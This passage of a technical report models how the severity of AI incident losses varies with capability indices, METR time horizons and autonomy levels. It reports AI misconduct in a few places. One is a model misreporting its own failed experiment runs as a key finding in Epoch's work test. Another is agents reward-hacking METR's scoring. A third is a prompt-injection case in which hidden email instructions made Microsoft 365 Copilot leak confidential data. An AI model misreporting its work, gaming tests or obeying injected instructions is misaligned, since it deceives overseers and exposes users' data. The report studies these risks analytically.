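This removes any efficiency gain that all developers share. But 50 exceedances spread over five years leave only ten for each year's comparison. The model also cannot forecast by itself, because nobody knows next year's β0 until losses from next year's AI models arrive. An insurer would have to extrapolate β0 from its trend over earlier years.

Open-weight models are the most promising place to try this, since Costa found a compute figure for all 35 of them. For closed models, compute is more useful for deciding which incidents to investigate first. If an incident involves a model that is probably among the largest of its year, the analyst can make the extra effort to find out which version it was, what it could do and what permissions it had.

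## Do combined benchmark scores measure the right thing?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores reflect much of what training compute misses, including better training methods, distillation and longer thinking time, and outsiders can test a closed model without knowing how its developer trained it. But a single benchmark stops separating strong models once they all get nearly everything right, which Ho and colleagues say usually happens within years or even months of its release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining benchmarks of very different difficulty.

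### How overlapping tests make one scale

Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If D is 160 and α is 0.1, a model at 150 should score about 27% and a model at 166 about 65%.

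One can also solve the formula for the distance between a model and a benchmark, given a score p:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

With a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 73% is ten points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is ten points below it. Suppose three models have each taken some of three tests, and all three tests have that slope.

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
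|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 73% | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | not tested | 73% | 27% |
| Newest model | not tested | not tested | 65% |

If we place the oldest model at 130, its scores put the easy test at 120 and the medium test at 140. The middle model is ten points above the medium test, at 150, and its 27% score on the hard test puts that test at 160. The newest model is then at 166, which is 36 points above the oldest, although the two models have no test in common.

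In real data, the slopes are also unknown and the scores are not fully consistent, so Epoch AI estimates model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes together from all the scores. The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks and now uses 59 to score 264 models. The slopes vary a lot, even between benchmarks of the same difficulty such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at ranking models close to its own difficulty, but it is informative over a narrower range than WeirdML.

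Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These units do not matter to a severity model, but the choice of curve does, since a different S-shape would have stretched some differences and shrunk others. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. Losses are one such quantity, so Lewis's objection applies to the ECI too.

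The index is convenient for forecasting because the best available score has risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If the scale σ doubled every ten points, σ for incidents involving the best models would grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

### What the Bayesian version changed

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced its single best fit with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The new method produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. An AI model's published ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

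Each set contains every model, so one can count how often one model beats another. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because two models may both have wide intervals when nobody knows exactly how hard a certain test is, yet one may still score higher in nearly every set. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI adjusts every set so that they score 130 and 150.

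Errors in a covariate usually pull its estimated effect towards zero, and we can estimate roughly how much from the published intervals. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the 90% interval was about five points wide, or a standard error of about 1.5. If the scores of the models in the incident data had a standard deviation of ten points, an error of that size would shrink β1 by only about 2%. If all the incidents involved recent top models, whose scores had a standard deviation of two points, it would shrink β1 by more than a third. The index is therefore precise enough for comparing incidents across several years, but not for comparing top models released within a few months of each other.

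Perfect scores are a further source of error. Under the formula, a score of exactly 100% would imply infinite capability, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this cut-off. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% puts a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it only 46 points above. The full fit reduces this effect because it allows for noise and uses the model's other scores. But the problem will grow as top models get perfect scores on more benchmarks. OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, one of the 59 benchmarks.

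### A fixed average instead

The testing company Artificial Analysis has a simpler index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company runs the same evaluations on every model under the same conditions, so it doesn't need to link models through shared tests.

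The two indices scale improvements differently. Going from 50% to 60% on an evaluation with a weight of 10% adds one point to the Artificial Analysis index, and so does going from 80% to 90%. On an ECI benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the first gain corresponds to about four points and the second to about eight. The Artificial Analysis index also has a maximum of 100, so it must flatten out as models approach that score, whereas the ECI has no upper limit.

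A few parts of the average measure conduct as well as ability. One evaluation of office software automation gives zero for any task where the model breaks a rule, and another rewards models for making fewer false statements. Each has a weight of only 5%, but they complicate a severity model because a higher score can mean that an AI model can do more or that it misbehaves less, and these could have opposite effects on losses.

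Artificial Analysis keeps its index useful by replacing evaluations that have become too easy, but this means scores from different dates may not be comparable. In June, the top score was 60, for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Artificial Analysis had new models grade some of the answers, which slightly raised scores, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63. Some of that three-point rise may have come from the change in graders. Version 5 then introduced a new set of evaluations, so an analyst could combine incidents from the whole year only if every model involved had a score on the same version.

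The June score for Fable 5 covered the product with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. A score like this suits incident data because it describes what customers used, including when a safeguard passed the request to a weaker model.

### Comparability across developers

The ECI covers recent closed models that lack compute data. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all have scores, while Costa's audit found no compute figure for any closed release from 2026. Coverage is worse for older and smaller models. Epoch AI excludes models released before 2023, requires at least four benchmark results, and prioritizes frontier models, so many small models have no score, including some that a fraudster might run at home. Voice cloners and image generators cannot be tested on mathematics or coding, although such systems account for about half of reported incidents.

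Even when two models both have scores, they may have been tested differently. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. The ECI can therefore reflect a combination of settings that no customer uses, while an incident may involve the cheapest setting. This method also favours models that people test more often. If five runs of one model differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best run would overstate the model's score by 3.5 points on average.

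The software around the model can matter more than its settings. EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard software, but 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's model. The ECI does not include ARC-AGI-3, but many of the scores it uses come from outside leaderboards and developers' own reports, which do not all use the same setup. Epoch AI lists like-for-like comparison of scores as work still to be done.

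Models with equal scores can also differ in ability because of contamination, where test items or close copies of them were in the training data, so a model may remember answers instead of working them out. Developers can also train for a benchmark without copying it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates the gap between open and closed models. That would distort the test proposed earlier, which compares incidents from open and closed models with the same index score to see whether safeguards matter. If σ doubles every ten points and open models' scores are five points too high, for example, the analyst would be comparing closed models with weaker open ones and could miss a real difference of about 40% in σ.

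Private tests help because nobody can train on tasks they have not seen. Artificial Analysis, for instance, uses a held-out set of 657 office-software tasks. Developers sometimes take similar precautions. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI retested the model on fresh cybersecurity benchmarks out of concern that known vulnerabilities had affected its results.

Some developers compute their own versions of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version for Claude Mythos Preview combines public and internal benchmarks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covers an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" in that model's system card. A 160 on one of these scales may not represent the same capability as a 160 on Epoch AI's. With at least two models scored on both scales, an analyst could estimate a linear conversion, but it would be rough because the tests differ.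 It may still be the best option for an incident involving an unreleased model, which outsiders can't test.

### Comparability over time

Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, adding a new model or benchmark can change an older model's ECI. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, its score was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the scale σ doubles every ten points, that two-point increase raises the model's predicted σ by 15%.

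A revision to the index causes problems if it moves AI models relative to one another, whereas shifting or stretching the whole scale would only change the units. An analyst should take every score from a single release of the index, save a copy, and refit the severity model when a new release comes out. Using the scores that were current on the date of each incident would mix releases and introduce errors for no benefit.

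Revisions to ECI scores are most likely at the top of the scale, where tests overlap least. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, one more ECI point adds 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but only 0.2 to a score of 98%. Once the best models are near the ceiling of most tests, their ranking depends on a few new, difficult tests. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. A model that does well on them could therefore get too high an ECI score until more results arrive.

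Benchmarks can contain errors. Epoch AI found errors in about 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers and 40% in the hardest tier. It rescales scores to correct for this, so a raw score of 40% on the easier tiers becomes about 70%. In its October reviews, Epoch AI graded one of eight benchmarks "Verified" and three "Flawed". It could not grade the other four because too little information about them had been published. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of errors in any one of them.

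### One number for several skills

The ECI's formula treats each model as having a single capability, a simplification that Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. The formula still fits fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. But its errors followed a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying places from images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

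Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, scaled to match the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 170. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra has a general score of 166, a record 170 for mathematics, and 164 for software engineering. In the same analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 has a general score of 164 and 167 for software engineering.

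Which of the two models is predicted to do more damage therefore depends on the score. Suppose again that σ doubles every ten points, and consider an incident in which a coding agent deletes a company's data. The predicted scale for Astra is 15% larger than for Fable 5.1 with the general score, but 19% smaller with the software score. Neither difference is large compared with the other uncertainties in a severity model.

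Researchers have also rebuilt the index with four skills instead of one. The skills that emerged were abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and the question-answering that older benchmarks test. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single index did. But because scores existed for only about 6% of the possible combinations of models and benchmarks, repeated fits produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last.

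For accidents caused by agents, the third skill looks like the most relevant covariate. Fifty exceedances are too few to justify using all four skills, because the three extra parameters would improve BIC only if they made the data over 350 times as probable. The four-skill model also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, whereas an attack may need several skills at once. A version that required all the skills together did not converge.

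Choosing which tests to combine requires a judgement about what matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where its makers expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. An insurer could build a composite the same way but choose the fields by how much money a failure could lose.

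### When equal scores hide unequal work

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which also had similar ECI scores, both met 65% of the criteria on average.

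A month later, the two kinds of test gave different results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks, but Astra averaged 65%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap would correspond to nine ECI points, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

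The 17-point gap between Fable and Astra is imprecise because there are so few tasks. If there were 11 tasks with equal weight, one task on which Fable got full marks and Astra got nothing would account for nine of those points. The tasks also come from one research organisation. Still, they require a model to gather context and exercise judgement, which benchmarks with easily graded answers mostly don't test.

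Failures of judgement may also be more relevant to losses than missed exam questions. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models under study too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A human reviewer could catch this error, but it could grow for weeks in a company that acted on such reports automatically. The work test does not measure how much money such mistakes would cost, so it gives a reason to doubt the ECI as a covariate but does not provide a replacement.

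### A general score or a score for the hazard

Epoch AI has a more specific index for hacking, the Cyber ECI. It includes cybersecurity benchmarks that are not part of the general index, and a model can have a Cyber ECI score without having a general one. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model on this index matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

A change in one capability moves a score specific to that capability more than it moves a general score. In the previous section's example, a developer removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. With a slope of 0.1, that is a fall of about eight points on a capability index. A cyber score based on similar tests would fall by about as much, and if σ halves with every ten-point fall, the predicted σ would drop by 43%. A general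 score that gave equal weight to 20 tests, only one of them a hacking test, would fall by 0.4 points, and the predicted σ would drop by 3%.

Domain scores are weaker measurements than combined scores, and using them leaves less data to fit. Epoch AI will publish a domain score for a model with as few as two informative benchmarks in the domain. A cyber score suits only cyber incidents. If 15 of 50 exceedances are cyber incidents, a model fitted to those alone has a standard error for β1 about 1.8 times as large as a model fitted to all 50, assuming the index varies equally in both groups. For many other harms, no suitable score exists. Skill at mathematics or coding, for example, is a poor predictor of how badly a chatbot might harm a suicidal user.

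Because the domain scores share a scale with the general one, an analyst can use both in a single model. Let G be the general score and H the score for the skill involved in the incident:

log σ = β0 + β1·G + β2·(H − G)

Only the specific skill matters if β2 equals β1, and the general score is enough if β2 is zero. Lee's figures would put H − G for a coding incident at −2 for GPT-6 Astra and +3 for Claude Fable 5.1.

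These gaps are small compared with the range of general scores. If G has a standard deviation of ten points across the incidents, H − G has a standard deviation of three, and the two are unrelated, the standard error of β2 will be more than three times that of β1. A few dozen losses will therefore rarely be enough to show which score to use. The cyber score is the better default for hacks, because the attack plainly depends on the skill that the tests measure. Rerunning the forecast with the general score would show how much the result depends on that choice.

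## Does the length of task an AI can complete predict how bad its failures are?

Time horizons are measured in human working time, so they are easier to interpret than ECI scores, which have no meaning outside the index. They also seem more closely related to harm, since an agent that can do a week's work alone should be able to do more damage than one that can do only a few minutes' worth. METR has published the main series of time horizons since March 2025.

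### From human hours to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to make timed attempts, typically about four per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times with the same instructions.

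For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log2(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human t to complete. Increasing a raises p at every task length, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/b doublings, because an 80% chance is odds of four to one and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

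*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons at its August 2025 release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The two horizons are about 2.5 doublings apart, so b is about 0.57, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. The curve predicts a 36% chance of success on a task of about four and a half hours. It would put the 99% horizon at half a minute, but METR does not report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort them.

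Task length leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the time horizon alone whether an agent was able to do a particular job.

The 80% horizon adds less information than it appears to. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom separately. An agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the curve gets flatter. Nguyen and Fithian report that giving every agent the same slope b predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared b, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both would give the same fit in a severity model that uses the logarithm of the horizon.

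When each model's success curve has its own slope, models can rank differently at the 50% horizon than at the 80% horizon. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest 80% horizon.

### A two-hour horizon is not two hours of running time

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than humans, so a "two-hour" task may take an agent well under an hour. An agent with a short horizon can run for weeks if its work consists of separate small jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

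An AI can cause a large loss by repeating a mistake on a short task. Suppose a customer-service agent wrongly approves a $200 refund, a one-minute job for a person. If it makes this mistake 10,000 times before anyone notices, the loss is $2 million. A far more capable agent that made the same mistake as often would lose the same amount, so the horizon would explain none of the severity.

### Three task suites and several trends

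The first version of the series had 170 tasks and showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019. For version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

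The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew from 4.0 doublings with the old horizons to 5.9 with the new ones. If the scale σ were four times as large for GPT-5 incidents as for GPT-4 incidents, an analyst would conclude that σ grows by 41% per doubling with the old horizons and by 26% with the new ones.

Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also uses a separate method to model a measure abbreviated as MCI, so anyone taking a covariate from it should record which measure they used.

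| Series | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.0, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

If σ doubles with each doubling of the horizon, the last column is also the predicted growth in σ over a one-year insurance policy. Even an insurer who knew β1 exactly would have to choose among these rates. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of trend to the version 1.1 data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

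An analyst studying old incidents might want to convert version 1.0 horizons into version 1.1 horizons. Costa regressed the log of the new horizon on the log of the old one for seven systems. If the versions differed only by a constant factor, the slope would be 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

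Suppose an analyst estimates from version 1.0 horizons that σ doubles each time the horizon doubles, then applies that rule to version 1.1 horizons. A capability gain that doubles the old horizon three times doubles the new one 3.6 times, so the analyst predicts that σ will be 12 times as large instead of eight. Dividing β1 by the estimated slope, 1.206, would correct this, but seven systems are too few to estimate the conversion precisely. The slope ranges from 1.126 to 1.275 when one system at a time is left out, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make the slope too low.

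As with the ECI, using one version throughout is safer but leaves fewer models to analyze. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0, partly because some were no longer available and others were far from the frontier when released.

### How wrong can a horizon be?

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all tasks lack valid human timings. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

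The task suite also has too few tasks that strong models fail. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called version 1.1 nearly saturated by February, and since May METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66.

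That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. A narrower interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, would still span 2.7 doublings, or about ten months. If σ doubles each time the horizon doubles, the predicted σ at the top of the narrower interval is 6.5 times the σ at the bottom.

Errors like these also shrink the estimate of β1 toward zero. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If every model in the incident data had an independent error of that size, the estimate would shrink by about 9% when the models' true horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings, and by nearly half when it was one doubling. The actual shrinkage should be smaller, because older models have narrower intervals and all the models are tested on the same tasks, so they share part of the error.

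Shared errors do much less damage, as a recent reanalysis helps to show. METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

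If every horizon is too short by a factor of 2.3, only β0 changes, and the predicted losses stay the same. Even the adjustment for failed attempts is almost uniform, since the gap between 28% and 47% is only a fifth of a doubling.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might matter more. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short. The horizons of the best models would then be too close to those of weaker models, and β1 would come out too large. METR's correction in March also changed the spacing between models. It fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons more than those of earlier models, and it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

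Even with perfect timings, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the version 1.1 data with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI agents than tasks taking two. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

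This could badly bias a forecast. Suppose σ is $1 million for incidents from models with three-minute and 30-minute horizons, $4 million at five hours, and quadruples with each further tenfold increase in horizon. A straight line fitted to the three observed groups on logarithmic scales predicts $6.3 million at 50 hours, but the true value is $16 million. Replacing task length with Nguyen and Fithian's measure of difficulty could help, but only if losses scale with difficulty. If they scale with the amount of work an agent does, the ordinary horizon would be the better covariate.

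Many incidents will involve models with no measured time horizon. METR has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every notable release. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement. It measured some open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's audit has a version 1.1 horizon. Estimating the missing horizons from ECI scores would add no information beyond the ECI itself.

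### From longer tasks to larger losses

The length of task an AI can complete might predict how severe its failures are because people often check an agent's work when the agent hands it over. A longer task allows more actions before that check, with later actions building on earlier ones. An agent that misreads a request to move a company's customer records to a new system may have altered every record by the time anyone looks, whereas someone would soon notice if it misread a request to rename one file.

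However, the damage depends on the tasks people assign, and a horizon measures only which tasks the agent could complete. The table compares an agent with a two-hour horizon to one with a 16-hour horizon, assuming that the loss from a failed task is proportional to its length and that both agents' success curves have GPT-5's slope.

| Agent's horizon | Length of assigned tasks | Failures per 100 tasks | Loss per failure |
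|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 50 | $10,000 |
| 16 hours | 2 hours | 16 | $10,000 |
| 16 hours | 16 hours | 50 | $80,000 |

If the firm keeps assigning two-hour tasks, the better agent fails about a third as often and each failure costs the same, so only the frequency of losses changes. If the firm assigns tasks eight times as long, failures are as common as before but cost eight times as much, so only the severity of losses changes.

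The argument does not require firms to accept a 50% failure rate, which few would for important work. At any fixed failure rate, the length of task a firm can assign grows in proportion to the horizon, as long as b stays the same. β1 depends on whether firms use better agents to take on longer work or to do the same work more reliably.

An insurer could investigate this by asking claimants how long the failed task would have taken an expert. With h for the agent's horizon and t for the task's length, the severity model would be

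log σ = β0 + β1·log2(h) + β2·log2(t)

A positive β2 with β1 near zero would mean that longer horizons increase severity only because people assign longer tasks. The time to the next human check would be an even more direct measure, but it depends on how the firm supervises the agent and is not a property of the model.

METR's scoring also does not account for the damage a failure causes, so an agent that gets stuck and asks for help receives the same score as one that gets stuck and deletes the database. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart also does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, although people have used it to argue about both.

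METR searches the runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. Human reviewers check the suspicious runs and correct their scores. METR also removed or changed some tasks for version 1.1 because they were easy to exploit. This makes the horizon a better measure of ability, but an agent's horizon can then fall because it cheated. An agent that cheats in real work may be more dangerous than an equally skilled one that doesn't.

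The connection is closer for deliberate attacks, because the attacker's success is itself the harm. With GPT-5's slope, an agent with a two-and-a-half-hour horizon has about a 24% chance of completing an attack that would take an expert ten hours, and an agent with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% chance. Repeated attempts make up for only part of this difference. Five independent attempts would give the weaker agent about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, but attempts are not independent, since GPT-5 fails consistently on some tasks.

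The extra successes raise severity only if longer attacks reach more valuable targets, such as by spreading from one employee's laptop to the whole company network. This is plausible for hacking, but nobody has used data on losses to estimate how quickly damage grows with the length of an attack.

The relationship may also weaken at long time horizons. Cotra argues that people can usually break months of work into smaller pieces, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might work together on projects of almost any size. In that case, a further doubling of the horizon would add little to the harm they could do. Cotra thinks this approach probably won't work fully, because even well-organised projects benefit when everyone understands the whole.

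### Benchmark tasks and real work

Incidents happen in real work, which is usually messier than METR's tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in the original study no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the November update found a similar weakness in newer ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and staff judged none of the designs useful. Opus 5.5 came close at "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

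OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's series were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google, which would make the benchmark-based horizons roughly nine hours and six hours.

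The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from ECI scores and the two companies' tasks differ from METR's and from each other. A constant gap between the METR and real-work horizons would not affect β1, just as a constant error in the human times would not. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If losses depend on the real-work horizon, a forecast that extends METR's trend would overstate the growth in severity, even if β1 was correct for past incidents.

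Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but different absolute levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In a follow-up comment at Transformer, the critic of the METR graph argues that the similar growth in other fields is weak support for the trend. Many of the human completion times in those fields are guesses, and developers train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks, so the same errors could appear in each.

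A thousandfold difference between two fields equals ten doublings, or three years of growth at the November rate. If the fields' growth rates are similar, an analyst can account for the difference by giving each field its own β0. If the rates differ, the analyst needs a horizon measured on each field's own kind of work. This is easiest to get for coding agents and hacking, which METR's tasks already cover. It would be hard even to define for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because the conversation is not a task that an expert could be timed completing.

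## Can the autonomy given to a system be measured and used?

A time horizon measures what an agent could do alone, while its autonomy level depends on what people allow it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treats it as a choice developers make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if it does a simple job in the background all day.

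What a system is permitted to do is different from how closely it is supervised. Feng and colleagues give the example of one agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised, and another that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy in their sense, but the other agent has far more ways to do damage.

Feng and colleagues consider copilots typical of the lowest level on their autonomy scale. But in 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this flaw, which Microsoft has fixed, as a case study. The danger came from what Copilot could read, so a severity model needs to include an agent's permissions as well as how closely people supervise it.

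### Scales for cars and agents

The best-known autonomy scale, from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, with at most warnings or emergency braking from the car. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At level 2 it controls both, but the driver must keep watching the road. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car never needs the driver to take over within its permitted area and conditions, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

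*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as evidence that an autonomy scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. But the levels omit some permissions that affect severity. Level 4 includes both cars allowed only on city streets and cars also allowed on motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

For AI agents, the TrustX framework adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, which take their names from the user's role.

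| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and does some tasks itself | Edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice | Pause it or request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
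| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the logs or press an emergency off-switch |

Other schemes number and name their levels differently. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases its levels on how people and AI share four kinds of authority and numbers them 0 to 4, so level 4 is the highest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one that describes the AI's role instead of the user's. That scale puts the "consultant" at level 2 and the "collaborator" at level 3, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' order. An incident record should therefore name the scale along with the level.

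Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets more human help in each round until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But a more capable model would need less help even if its permissions and approval rules stayed the same, so this test partly measures capability again. They also suggest that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Investigators could easily look up the certificate after an incident, but the agent may have been running at a lower level at the time.

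### One slope or several?

The simplest way to use the level in a severity model is to enter it as a number from 1 to 5. This assumes that each step up multiplies the scale σ by the same factor, although the steps are quite different changes. Between levels 2 and 3 the user may lose the ability to take over, while between levels 4 and 5 the last approvals disappear. It is safer to give each level above the lowest its own coefficient:

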